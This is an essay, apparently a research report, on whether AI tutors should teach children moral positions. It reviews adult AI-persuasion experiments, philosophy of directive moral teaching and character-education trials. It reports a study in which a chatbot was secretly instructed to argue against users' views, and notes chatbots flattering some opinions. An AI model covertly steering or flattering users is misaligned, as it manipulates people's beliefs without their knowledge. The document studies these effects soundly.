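The evidence on moral advice itself comes from adults. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, ran their experiment in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. They asked the chatbot several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it gave answers both for and against. They then showed Americans one of these answers, followed by a version of the trolley problem. In this problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or pushes a stranger into its path.

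People's judgements moved towards whichever advice they had read, and telling them it came from a chatbot made almost no difference. Afterwards, 80% said they would have judged the same way without the advice. That cannot be true of all of them, because the judgements they said they would have made also differed according to the advice. The analysis covered only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly recalled both the advice and its source, so the effect on people who skim might be smaller. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then, so the finding about the chatbot may well be more out of date than the finding about how people respond to advice.

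Later work supports it, with some exceptions. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found in two studies with 1,925 participants that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's did. Decisions based on negative emotions were harder to shift, so a tutor might find some of a child's moral views, such as her horror at cruelty, harder to change than others.

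People can also follow advice from a source they say they trust less. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026), Landes, Francis and Everett found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but AI persuaded them equally in everyday moral dilemmas. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 6,896 people in 12 countries. So if children said in a survey that they wouldn't trust a chatbot on right and wrong, that would be weak evidence that it doesn't influence them.

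Landes and colleagues also varied the reasons that the AI gave. Advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice with none, although absurd reasons could undermine it. People seemed to defer to an answer that looked good enough. If children do the same, a tutor that carefully explains why eating meat is wrong may win their agreement even if the explanation did little to persuade them.

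### AI against expert persuaders

Longer conversations can move adults' political views a good deal. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had either an AI system or a human try to persuade adults on one of ten British policy questions, in text conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the questions, prepared in advance and could earn bonuses, but the AI systems still moved people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

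AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

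This suggests that a tutor could reduce its influence on a contested question by answering briefly. But long replies may work less well on a 12-year-old, who reads more slowly and may stop after the first paragraph.

Most of the effect faded among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The participants and persuaders were also strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. For a child, those include her parents and perhaps a favourite teacher who has told the class what she thinks.

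### Hidden arguments and open ones

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes rarely sit through 14 minutes of argument about policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 American adults to use a chatbot they had built. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The instructions limited each argument to a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally.

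After eight weeks, this group's views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. That is about 1 percentage point in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, too small to distinguish from no change. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. Immediately afterwards, their views had moved by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

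The hidden arguments were rare and short. Four in ten people in the first group never encountered one, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity does not fully explain the result, because people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, yet their views moved no further. A passing remark in a conversation about something else may be a weak way to persuade anyone.

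The two treatments differed in length, timing and whether the conversation was about the subject, as well as in openness, so their results don't show that hiding an argument makes it harmless. An earlier test on the same platform separates some of these factors. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The slanted version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. That is five times the effect of the hidden remarks about basic income, though the slant was just as secret.

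The girl's question about abortion resembles this test more than the eight-week one. She brings up the subject herself, so a tutor with a hidden slant can apply it to the whole answer without waiting for the subject to come up. The test also compared a one-sided chatbot with a balanced one, which is close to the choice between directive and non-directive teaching.

The effect on overall views fell to 0.10 standard deviations three weeks later and was no longer detectable after nine. The effect on one factual belief was more persistent. People who had talked to the slanted chatbot remained less likely, for about eight weeks, to think that scientists consider social media harmful. Moral opinions often rest on factual beliefs, so a tutor that overstated or understated what scientists know about animal pain, without ever calling meat-eating wrong, could influence a child's view for longer than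 it would by simply stating a moral opinion.

How often children ask also matters. Only 0.04% of conversations on Velez and colleagues' platform concerned abortion. At that rate, the girl would bring it up about once every five years if she had ten conversations a week. Schoolwork could easily raise that rate, and she may ask much more often about friends or food.

### What nobody should assume about children

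Krügel, Hackenburg and Velez and their colleagues all studied adults, and their results could overstate or understate the effect on children. A child often has no settled view to defend and knows fewer counterarguments. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue. But parents, friends and teachers will keep telling children their own views long after the children have forgotten the chatbot's reply. Vollmer and colleagues' robot experiment is a reason to expect children to be easier to sway than adults, although it tested judgments about the lengths of lines.

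It is just as uncertain whether results on political views apply to moral ones. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. A girl from a devout family might be very hard to persuade about abortion but fairly easy to persuade about eating meat. The trolley experiments did test moral judgement, but on a dilemma that few people connect to their upbringing or religion.

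These experiments also do not show what happens over years. Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for up to ten months after their conversations. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but dropped it because the hidden effect was so small. They therefore don't know how long the effect of the open conversation lasted. A child might use the same tutor from age 9 to 17, and the effects of its answers could add up, or each could fade before the next answer. Vollmer and colleagues warned in 2018 that little was known about how social robots affect children's development in the long term. The newer experiments by Haber and Langer do not address this, since they tested what children believed or recognised at one point in time.

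A reasonable guess is that a tutor's clear answer to a direct moral question would noticeably shift some children's views that day, but most of the shift would fade by the next school year unless something reinforced it. This guess is based almost entirely on evidence from adults, and a good study of children could overturn it.

### A study that would settle the matter

The study would randomly assign each school one of four versions of the same tutor, one for each policy. Where the tutor takes a side, it would take one side in half the schools and the other side in the rest, so that researchers could separate its influence from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway. In another group, a human teacher would give the same answers, providing the comparison that Vollmer and colleagues lacked.

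Researchers would ask pupils for their views beforehand, on the same day, a month later and then every year until they left school. They would also need to ask how sure pupils were and whether they could give the best argument for the other side. Two children may both come to think that eating meat is wrong, one because she has weighed the reasons and the other because the tutor told her so. The tutor's logs would show how often each child raised a moral question, and a company could start counting these now.

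A lasting effect would be hard to detect. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 120 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as that of Velez and colleagues' open conversation. If only a seventh of that effect remained after a year, roughly the share that remained in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, each group would need about 6,000. A study that assigned whole schools would need even more, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another.

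Ethics also limits the experiments researchers can run. Few parents would let them argue a child into a position on abortion, and an ethics board would probably refuse even if the parents agreed. Researchers could use milder questions, such as whether zoos are wrong, and tell the children afterwards what they had done. But a debriefing that undid the influence would also prevent them from measuring how long it would have lasted.

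The one-sided versions may therefore have to be limited to short experiments, while the long study compares the other policies, which parents are more likely to accept. A ministry that planned to give every school a tutor could recruit enough pupils for the long study by randomly assigning one of those policies to each school.

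## Teaching some moral positions as right

Under the first of the four policies, the tutor teaches moral positions as right. Few parents would object if it taught that slavery was wrong, but many would object if it taught that abortion is wrong, and many others if it taught that abortion is acceptable. A company that adopts this policy therefore has to decide which positions its tutor may teach. Teachers have long faced the same decision, and philosophers of education have proposed three main tests for making it.

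### Three tests of what is settled

The behavioural test treats a question as open if people disagree about it. Its main attraction is probably that a company could apply it with an opinion poll. But at least a few people disagree about almost any question. Aldridge's *Reading Task*, a guide for philosophy students, gives the example of people who deny that the earth is round, but no school would present the earth's shape as an open question. A company could set a threshold, such as disagreement by one adult in ten, but it would struggle to explain why ten per cent was better than five or twenty.

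The epistemic test treats a question as open only if reasonable arguments support more than one answer. The philosopher Robert Dearden proposed it in 1981. Michael Hand, its best-known defender, argued for it in a 2008 article and answered a further criticism in *Revisited* (2026). Tillson's *When to teach for belief* (2017) explains that, under the test, teachers should teach claims known to be true as true, correct pupils who believe claims known to be false, and explain claims that are only live possibilities without steering pupils. Tillson would limit the test to matters where a false belief does serious harm.

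The political test treats a question as settled if it can be answered from the shared public values of a liberal democracy, chiefly its basic rights and liberties. It treats all other questions as private matters on which schools should not take sides. In *The Poverty of Contractarian Moral Education*, Clayton and Stevens prefer an approach of this kind, taken from the political philosopher John Rawls. Free and equal citizens who reason in good faith will still disagree about religion and ethics, so public institutions should rely on principles that citizens can share anyway.

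Hand objects that the political test confuses teaching with coercion. The state should not force anyone to eat healthily, but schools can reasonably encourage it. In *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, Tillson (2023) also rejects the political approach, arguing that it either has absurd consequences or is undermined by attempts to avoid them.

The tests give different results for the 12-year-old's three questions and for two others, slavery and same-sex marriage.

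| Question | Behavioural test | Epistemic test | Political test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong to shut out a classmate because of her religion? | Nearly settled: yes | Settled: yes | Settled at school, but friendship is private |
| Is it wrong to eat meat? | Open | Open for Hand, settled for Tillson: yes | Open |
| Is abortion wrong? | Open | Probably open | Open, though basic rights may settle what the law should be |
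| Is slavery wrong? | Settled now: yes. Open in 1850 | Settled: yes, in 1850 too | Settled now: yes. In 1850, depends on whose values count |
| Is same-sex marriage wrong? | Open | Probably settled for Hand: no | Disputed |

The tests differ most clearly on slavery. In the United States in 1850, the behavioural test would have treated whether slavery was wrong as an open question. The political test would have done no better if it took public values from American law, which protected slavery. It would have given the right answer only if the company had asked what a liberal democracy ought to value, which requires the kind of moral argument the test was supposed to avoid. By the epistemic test, slavery was wrong beyond reasonable doubt even then, because the arguments for it were bad. But someone has to judge those arguments, and in 1850 many of the people judging them would have owned slaves.

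Roughly a third of Americans oppose same-sex marriage, so it fails the behavioural test. In *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?* (2007), Hand applied the epistemic test to whether homosexual acts are wrong. He found none of the three arguments he examined for that view defensible, and concluded that teachers should actively promote the view that such acts are morally acceptable. The legal philosopher John Finnis has defended the opposite view at length, so a teacher who accepts Hand's conclusion must judge a distinguished scholar's arguments unreasonable. Accepting it would still leave open the political question of whether the state should marry same-sex couples. Other philosophers had reached Hand's conclusion using the political test, but Hand points out that they disagree about which values a liberal state endorses.

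People who use the same test can also disagree. Tillson and Hand both use the epistemic test, but Tillson thinks killing animals for food is decisively wrong, while Hand finds the arguments inconclusive. A company that adopted the epistemic test would still have to choose between these views before its tutor could answer the girl's question about meat.

### Which test OpenAI uses

OpenAI kept its exception for fundamental human rights violations when it made its models more neutral in early 2025, according to The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral*. The exception's wording suggests the political test, but that test would settle many more questions. Freedom of religion and equal treatment are basic rights in any liberal democracy, yet few people would call leaving a girl out at lunch a fundamental human rights violation.

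OpenAI's examples, genocide and slavery, do not show which test it has in mind, because both are now settled under all three tests. Other parts of its rules mix the tests. The company wants a plain answer where no valid opposing view exists, which is close to the epistemic test, but it also gives views space partly according to how widely people accept them, which is closer to the behavioural test.

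The human rights exception seems to depend on near-universal agreement, so it probably works as a strict behavioural test. Such a test suits a company whose customers hold a wide range of views, but a tutor that follows it will present some questions as open even when the reasons for one answer are much stronger.

### Hand's case that some morality is settled

Hand's book *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018) argues that teachers can teach some moral positions as right without indoctrination. *Moral education and the justification of basic moral standards* (Hand, 2019) states the problem as three plausible claims: that moral education aims to have children hold moral standards and believe them justified, that reasonable people disagree about what morality requires and why, and that teaching a standard as justified when reasonable people disagree about it is indoctrination. If reasonable people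 disagree about every part of morality, then all moral education is indoctrination, but Hand argues that their disagreement does not extend to all of it.

To show this, Hand begins with what it means to hold a moral standard such as "do not steal". A person who holds a standard intends to follow it, usually does, and feels bad when she doesn't. The standard is a moral one for her if she also expects everyone else to follow it and supports some kind of penalty for those who don't. Because she is then making demands on other people, Hand thinks she should have a good reason for the standard that does not already assume morality.

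Hand finds the reason in three facts about human life, which he takes from Thomas Hobbes, David Hume and later philosophers. People are roughly equal, in that even the strongest cannot safely ignore the anger of the rest. They care about others, but less about strangers than about themselves and their families. They compete for resources because there are not enough for everyone. These facts make any human group prone to conflict and to breakdowns in cooperation, which Hand calls the problem of sociality. Self-interest and sympathy help, but not reliably enough, so people also need to commit themselves, and hold one another, to some shared rules.

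The rules Hand derives forbid killing, causing harm, stealing, extorting, lying and cheating. They also require people to treat others fairly, keep promises and help those in need. Since everyone has a strong reason to want these rules in force, a teacher can explain that reason and a child can accept the rules because she understands it. Hand argues that the reason holds for people of any religion, who may also have reasons of their own.

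The argument covers only basic standards. *Moral education in the community of inquiry* (Hand) argues that teachers should persuade pupils to accept standards such as not cheating and keeping promises, and to reject prohibitions that have no good justification, such as those on masturbation and homosexual acts. On whether to avoid meat or to vote in elections, teachers should explain the arguments for and against and let pupils form their own views. The rule against killing does not settle abortion, because people disagree about whether it protects a foetus. Of the girl's three questions, only the one about her classmate clearly qualifies for direct teaching.

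### What counts as indoctrination

Indoctrination means getting someone to hold a belief in a way that bypasses or disables their assessment of the reasons for it. A teacher who shames pupils into agreeing with her indoctrinates them, even if she is right. Philosophers disagree about whether indoctrination must also be intentional. John White has argued since 1967 that it must. In his recent version of the view, the indoctrinator tries to prevent reflection on a belief. Hand (2018), in *Moral education and indoctrination*, instead defines indoctrination by its result. A belief that does not rest on evidence and argument is hard to correct with evidence and argument, which is bad for the pupil whatever the teacher intended.

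Hand's definition works better for AI tutors because it defines indoctrination by its result rather than by the teacher's intention. It is unclear whether a language model intends anything, and the people who built the tutor may have only wanted it to give helpful answers. On White's definition, a tutor could leave thousands of children with moral beliefs they never examine and still not count as indoctrinating them. Researchers could also test for indoctrination in Hand's sense by asking children why they hold a belief and what would change their minds.

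But this definition creates a difficulty for Hand. He argues that a teacher needs pressure or manipulation only when the arguments are inconclusive, because decisive arguments are persuasive on their own. A child can still hear a decisive argument and believe its conclusion for some other reason. In Landes and colleagues' study, advice persuaded adults just as well without good reasons. Similarly, the girl could hear an excellent argument against excluding people and agree only because the tutor told her so.

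Tillson points out that relying on an authority can also be rational if the authority is reliable, and children learn most of what they know about the planets this way. This defence is weaker for morality, because a child can't use marked homework to check whether the tutor is reliable. A company that wants to avoid indoctrination would therefore have to give children reasons for the moral positions its tutor teaches and check whether they understand them.

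### Objections to the theory

White imagines a pupil who sees that society would collapse if nobody accepted a rule against stealing, but also that stealing some sweets from the newsagent won't cause this. Hand replies that his argument concerns whether to have a lasting commitment against stealing, rather than whether to take the sweets on a particular afternoon. Someone who only pretended to have the commitment would need to keep up the act with everyone, including her family. She would also have to lack the concern that most people feel for those they harm.

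The appeal to sympathy is the strongest part of this reply, because many people do get away with pretending. In *The Moral Contract, Sympathy and Becoming Human* (2019), Aldridge observes that 14-year-olds often raise the same objection in class. Hand welcomes this (*In defence of rational moral education*, 2019), provided teachers bring out the best answers to it. An AI tutor would need those answers too, because a clever teenager is likely to raise the objection.

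Clayton and Stevens object to the theory's foundation, the idea that morality consists of rules for mutual advantage. Many leading moral philosophers of the past half-century, including Rawls, Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon, reject that idea. If disagreement among able people makes a question open, Hand's own justification is open, and teaching it as true would be indoctrination by his standard. Hand replies that only the state of the arguments determines whether a question is open. But then he has to show that all these philosophers are mistaken, and Clayton and Stevens reasonably ask for more argument than he gives.

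The dispute over Hand's justification may matter more to philosophers than to a tutor company. As Clayton and Stevens acknowledge, philosophers who reject it generally agree that harm and theft are wrong. A tutor can teach a child not to steal, and give her reasons she can follow, without claiming that morality exists for mutual advantage.

But the foundation affects whom morality protects. If moral rules exist because people can help and harm one another, the powerful have little reason to respect those who can do neither. Tillson suggests that a society might keep slaves, or abuse outsiders, and still enjoy peace and cooperation. Hand answers that no group can safely oppress others forever, and that people feel some sympathy for outsiders. That answer is hard to reconcile with history, since some slave societies lasted for centuries. An argument that gives only uncertain support to the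 claim that slavery is wrong is a poor basis for a tutor's moral teaching.

The excluded classmate is a small-scale example of the same problem. If she is the only child of her religion, the others could leave her out all year and the class would still function. A better reason not to exclude her is that it hurts her and she has done nothing to deserve it. Hand's theory allows for this reason, because he accepts that other sound arguments may justify the same standards or additional ones.

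In *Directive teaching in the community of moral inquiry*, Cam (2020) raises the more practical difficulty that even basic standards have exceptions. People should keep their promises, but perhaps not when doing so will almost certainly cause great harm. In *Directing moral inquiry* (2020), Hand rejects the conclusion that every moral standard is controversial. Even if he is right, a tutor could still go wrong, because children mostly ask about particular cases. A girl who has promised not to tell anyone that her friend is being bullied already knows that promises matter, and wants to know whether to keep this one.

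Which moral standards count as settled can also depend on disputed facts. Hand lists the prohibition on smacking children as controversial. The philosopher Doret de Ruyter objected that research had already shown smacking to be ineffective at teaching moral rules. Hand read the same research differently, but accepted that if she was right, teachers should teach the prohibition as justified. This is sensible, and it means that a tutor company would have to keep reviewing its list of settled standards.

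Sowey and Lockrobin, in *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry*, agree with Hand that teachers can pass on moral beliefs without indoctrinating, but warn that teachers will sometimes mistake a controversial standard for a settled one. *Moving beyond rationalistic responses to the concern about indoctrination in moral education* raises a similar worry about Hand's own argument. If the argument fails, a teacher who presents it as decisive may indoctrinate students without noticing.

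Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, argues that the debate over criteria rests on false assumptions. A teacher who agreed could stop looking for a general test and judge each lesson individually. A company has less freedom to do this because it has to write rules and train a model before it knows which child will ask what.

### Answering the question about the classmate

Under this policy, the tutor could tell the 12-year-old something like this:

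"Yes, it's wrong to shut someone out because of her religion. It hurts her, and she hasn't done anything to deserve it. You don't have to be close friends with everybody, and some families like their children's closest friends to share their faith. That's different from making sure a girl has nobody to sit with. Can you think of a reason that would make it fair? If you can, we can talk about whether it's a good one. Is this about something that happened in your class?"

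The reply separates the settled question of shutting someone out from the more open question of choosing close friends, so a family that prefers friendships within its faith need not feel accused. The tutor invites the girl to test the reasons, but the reply is still directive because the tutor aims to have her agree.

The tutor could also lead the girl to the same conclusion without stating it. Directive teaching need not be what Hand calls didactic, or teaching by telling. His example is a mathematics teacher who guides pupils step by step to a solution she already knows. A tutor could likewise ask the girl how she would feel in her classmate's place, and keep asking questions until she reached the conclusion. In *The role of directive moral teaching* (2020), Knight draws on experience of writing a primary school ethics curriculum in New South Wales to support this kind of guidance, and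 would direct pupils more than Hand would. But if the tutor hides its conclusion behind questions, the girl may think she reached it unaided.

Tillson notes that two teachers could behave identically even though only one intended to persuade, so knowing a teacher's intention has limited practical use. He suggests looking at actions, such as which answers the teacher marks wrong. This is a useful check on a tutor that marks homework. Suppose the girl writes an essay arguing that pupils should mix only with children of their own religion. A tutor following this policy would tell her the conclusion is wrong and explain why. It could still base the mark on how well she argued, which would give her less reason to write whatever she thinks the tutor wants.

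Even an excellent reply is a small part of what Hand means by moral education. Children also acquire moral commitments through instructions, rewards, punishments and the example of other people, including how they react when someone behaves badly. A tutor can give instructions and praise, but it can't sit with the excluded girl at lunch or show the 12-year-old an adult she admires doing so.

### Does direct teaching work?

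The best-known early evidence is discouraging. Between 1928 and 1930, the American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published three volumes of studies on children's character. They gave about 11,000 children, mostly aged 8 to 16, chances to cheat, lie or steal when it seemed nobody would find out. In one method, they collected test papers, secretly copied the answers, and returned the papers for the children to mark themselves. They then compared the two versions to see who had changed their answers.

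Many children cheated in one situation and not in another. The correlation between one test of honesty and another was only about 0.2, where 1 would mean that the same children always came out as the most honest. Knowing what was right was only weakly related to doing it, and Sunday school attendance was hardly related to cheating. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg later used these results to argue against teaching children lists of virtues.

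The results don't show that moral teaching is useless, though. Hartshorne and May did not randomly assign children to receive it, so they could not isolate its effect. A single test is also a poor measure of a child's honesty, as a single question is of mathematical ability. When researchers combine several tests, children's behaviour looks more consistent.

Eight decades later, the Social and Character Development Research Consortium reported a much stronger test in the Institute of Education Sciences' *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (2010). Researchers randomly assigned 84 American elementary schools either to adopt one of seven programmes or to carry on as usual. NCJRS (2010), a US government research library, records that they followed one cohort of pupils from third to fifth grade, roughly ages 8 to 11, between autumn 2004 and spring 2007.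 The study collected information from more than 6,000 pupils, caregivers, teachers and principals, according to JJIE's *Social Training for Kids Doesn't Improve School Performance*.

Sparks (2010), in *Character Education Found to Fall Short in Federal Study*, described a federal study of character education programmes as the largest up to that time. The researchers found no evidence that the programmes improved pupils' social and character development, whether overall, for individual programmes or for particular groups of pupils. Behaviour, academic performance and pupils' views of their school did not improve either.

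One explanation is that the comparison schools were also teaching character. The Institute of Education Sciences noted that these schools used similar activities as standard practice, though less than the schools with the new programmes. The trial therefore compared more character education with less, so it cannot show what would happen to children who received none. It does suggest that adding a typical programme to an ordinary American school achieves little.

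Later research is more favourable. *A Comprehensive Meta-analysis of Character Education Programs* (Brown et al., 2023) combined 214 studies and found an average benefit of about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. However, the review pools very different programmes and outcomes, and includes studies with weaker designs than the federal trial. The trial is probably a better guide to what a school should expect from an ordinary programme, though the review suggests that some programmes do better.

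None of these studies tested a tutor that answers a child's own question. Such a tutor might work better than a scheduled lesson, because the girl asks when the matter is on her mind and can describe what happened, or worse, because nobody sees what she does the next day. Persuasion experiments suggest that a clear answer may change what some children think for a while, but the federal trial measured behaviour over three years. The girl might agree that leaving her classmate out is wrong and still do it because her friends do. A company testing this policy should find out how children treat one another as well as what they tell the tutor.

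### One company and millions of children

Anthropic's worry about how many people Claude talks to applies most strongly to this policy. Many people who would accept a teacher telling her class that eating meat is wrong will object to a company's tutor telling millions of children the same, even if the tutor uses the same words and gives the same reasons.

A company doesn't make mistakes more often just because its AI tutor reaches more children, but each mistake can affect all of them. Suppose teachers and a company each wrongly treat an open moral question as settled one time in ten. On average, the same share of children is misled either way. But with separate teachers, about one child in ten is misled on any given question, while a single company misleads either all of the children or none.

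A child who has many teachers is also better protected against their mistakes. If each teacher has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong about a moral question, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that more than half of ten teachers are wrong about it is about 1 in 7,000. If she relies on one tutor throughout her school years, with the same error rate, and it never changes its answer, the chance is 1 in 10. The difference is smaller in practice, because teachers share textbooks, training and the prejudices of their time. In the American South in 1850, ten teachers would have given a white child little protection from the view that slavery was acceptable.

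When everyone learns the same mistake, fewer people are left to point it out. But a company's mistake may be easier to find and correct than one taught by many teachers, because anyone can criticise a published rule and one revision can change the answer for every child. Retraining a million teachers would take much longer. This advantage depends on the company publishing the rules its tutor follows and listening to critics.

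Who controls an AI tutor is a more serious concern than how many children it reaches. A national curriculum also teaches millions of children, but voters can replace the government that wrote it. A company answers mainly to its owners and customers, and a government might pressure it in private. OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for "undermining human autonomy", but parents have no vote on how the company interprets that promise. A new owner could change what the tutor teaches about abortion without any child noticing.

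The objection is weak in the case of the excluded classmate. Children would lose nothing of value if they all learned that it is wrong to shut someone out because of her religion. A neutral tutor would also reach millions of children, and if it presented exclusion as an open question, it would mislead them about the state of the arguments, which Hand considers "tantamount to deception". The objection is much stronger for eating meat and abortion, where the company could easily be wrong and many children would otherwise hear different views from different adults.

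A company should therefore have to meet a higher standard than a teacher before its tutor teaches a position as right. It could require decisive arguments and ask people from opposing moral and religious traditions to judge them separately. The tutor would take a side only if nearly all of those people agreed. This standard would rule out teaching either that abortion is wrong or that it is acceptable, but would probably allow the reply about the classmate.

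The higher standard would sometimes prevent a tutor from teaching a moral position that it should teach. A panel of respected white Americans in 1850 would have stopped it from teaching that slavery was wrong, while a panel that included enslaved people would at least have heard why slavery was wrong. A company choosing reviewers for the classmate question would need to include people who had been the only child of their religion in a class.

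## Presenting the main views without taking sides

If a company won't let its tutor teach that abortion is wrong or that it is acceptable, the tutor still has to answer the girl. It could tell her what people believe about abortion and why, and let her decide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do roughly this by default, and many teachers tried it in the 1960s and 1970s. Even with this approach, somebody has to make several moral judgements before the tutor can present the main views.

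### Writing a neutral reply about abortion

Most adults would probably accept this as a neutral reply to a 12-year-old who asks whether abortion is wrong:

"People disagree about this. Many believe that a human life matters as much before birth as after it, so ending a pregnancy is as wrong as killing anyone else. Some of them believe this for religious reasons. Others say there's no later moment when a life suddenly starts to count. Many other people believe that an embryo isn't yet a person with a right to life, or that no woman should have to stay pregnant against her will. And plenty of people think whether it's wrong to end a pregnancy depends on how far along it is, or on why the woman wants to end it. I can tell you more about any of these views if you like."

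Before writing a summary of the main views, the company had to decide that the question is open, by the epistemic criterion or some other test, and then choose which views to include. The philosopher Michael Tooley argued in 1972 that even newborn babies lack a right to life, but hardly any company would present that view to a child. A company could leave it out because few people hold it, because the arguments for it are bad or because it is shocking. On other subjects, each of these reasons would exclude different views. A rule against unpopular views, for instance, would have kept the case against eating meat out of most Western classrooms for the past two centuries.

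The tutor also has to state each view at its strongest. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says Claude should describe each side in ways that side would recognise and support. But the argument that most impresses outsiders may not be the one believers rely on. Don Marquis argued in 1989 that killing a foetus is wrong because it deprives the foetus of a future like ours. A child with no religion can weigh that argument, but a religious opponent of abortion might not recognise it as their own reason. On the other side, Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1971 that even if a foetus has a full right to life, it has no right to use a woman's body without her consent. To pick the strongest case for each side, the company has to judge which arguments are good, a judgment it had hoped to leave to the child.

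The company also has to decide how much space to give each side. The reply above has 46 words on the view that abortion is wrong and 28 on the view that it is acceptable, a difference few readers would notice. The company could give the two sides equal space. It could also base the space on how many people hold each view, as OpenAI partly does, but then the same tutor would presumably give different replies in Sierra Leone and Sweden. If it based the space on the strength of the arguments, it would have to judge them again.

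Single words can also bias the answer. A tutor that says "unborn baby" partly concedes the case against abortion. Anthropic wants Claude to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones where possible. "Embryo" and "foetus" are medical terms, but many opponents of abortion hear them as ways to avoid saying "baby". The sample reply states each side's view in that side's own language, using "killing" for opponents and "against her will" for supporters. This is defensible, but a child who reads quickly might remember only "killing".

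The way a balanced answer ends can also take a side. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested balanced replies that closed with a sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child would not call it a trade-off, and may not find the other side reasonable, so it is safer for a tutor to stop after the last view.

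### The teacher as neutral chair

The British educationist Lawrence Stenhouse designed a course in which the teacher takes no side. His Humanities Curriculum Project ran from 1967 to 1972, when the government was about to raise the school leaving age to 16 and schools needed something worthwhile to do with the older pupils. MacDonald (1975), in *Safari Profiles*, records trials in 36 schools in England and Wales. Stenhouse's team held that a teacher in a democracy should handle controversial questions of value by having teenagers discuss subjects such as war, poverty and the family, while she chaired the discussion and kept her own views out of it.

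Rudduck (1988), in *Changing the World of the Classroom by Understanding It*, explains that a teacher's authority might give her views undue weight with pupils. Teachers also disagree with one another, and often with their pupils' parents. The teacher had to be neutral only about conclusions, and still had to set standards for how pupils gave reasons and interpreted evidence, which came in packs of articles, poems, photographs and film.

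In one trial school, the pupils stayed silent when given these readings, and the teachers suspected that the texts were too hard. In *A curriculum for the study of human affairs*, John Elliott, a member of the team, describes interviewing the pupils. They disagreed with the readings but kept quiet because they assumed the teacher agreed with the texts. One explained that the teacher wouldn't have handed them out otherwise. A child could similarly conclude from the sample reply that the tutor must be against abortion because it put that view first.

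The team also gave teachers questions to ask themselves when they played back recordings of their lessons. Did they often tell pupils that a point was interesting? Did they ask "Do we all agree?" when they could have asked who saw it differently? Did they draw attention to the parts of a text that supported their own opinion? A company that makes AI tutors could check its chat logs with the same questions. Chatbots often praise their users, and a tutor that says "Great point!" to one opinion on abortion and "I see" to the opposite one suggests to the child that the first is better.

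MacDonald, who worked on the project's evaluation, reports that individual reactions ranged from "dismal failure to spectacular success". The testing programme had serious flaws, but its results suggested that pupils gained in language skills and self-esteem when their teachers had training.

The team tried materials on race relations in six schools, and the Schools Council, one of the project's funders, then blocked further work on them. Bagley reports in *Teaching About Race Relations* that when specially trained neutral chairs used the materials, pupils' attitudes showed a moderate, statistically significant shift towards tolerance. This is some evidence that pupils can move towards a good answer without a teacher who argues for it, even on racial prejudice, where many people would say a teacher should not be neutral.

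Stenhouse's approach may not carry over to an AI tutor. In his classrooms, other pupils supplied much of the disagreement, and a discussion could last for weeks. When a child is alone with an AI tutor, the tutor picks the evidence, presents every side and chairs the discussion, so nobody else is there to object if it favours one side.

### Values clarification and the charge of relativism

Values clarification was far more popular in American schools, and one handbook of exercises sold 600,000 copies. Louis Raths, Merrill Harmin and Sidney Simon set out the approach in *Values and Teaching* (1966). Pupils examined their own values, not evidence about an issue as Stenhouse's pupils did. A value counted as a pupil's own if she had chosen it freely, from alternatives and after thinking about the consequences, cherished it, would say so in public, and acted on it repeatedly. ASCD's *Synthesis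 of Research / In Search of Effective Character Education* (1993), a review from an American educators' association, notes that teachers withheld their opinions for fear of influencing pupils and were supposed to respect whatever values the pupils arrived at.

Critics accused the method of relativism, the view that no moral position is better than any other. An exchange in Raths, Harmin and Simon's own book shows why. A pupil asks whether the class can decide for itself whether to be honest in tests. The teacher replies that pupils can decide on the value, but that honesty will be the rule for tests in this classroom, and gives no reason why honesty is better. A pupil could easily conclude that the rule rests only on the teacher's preference and authority.

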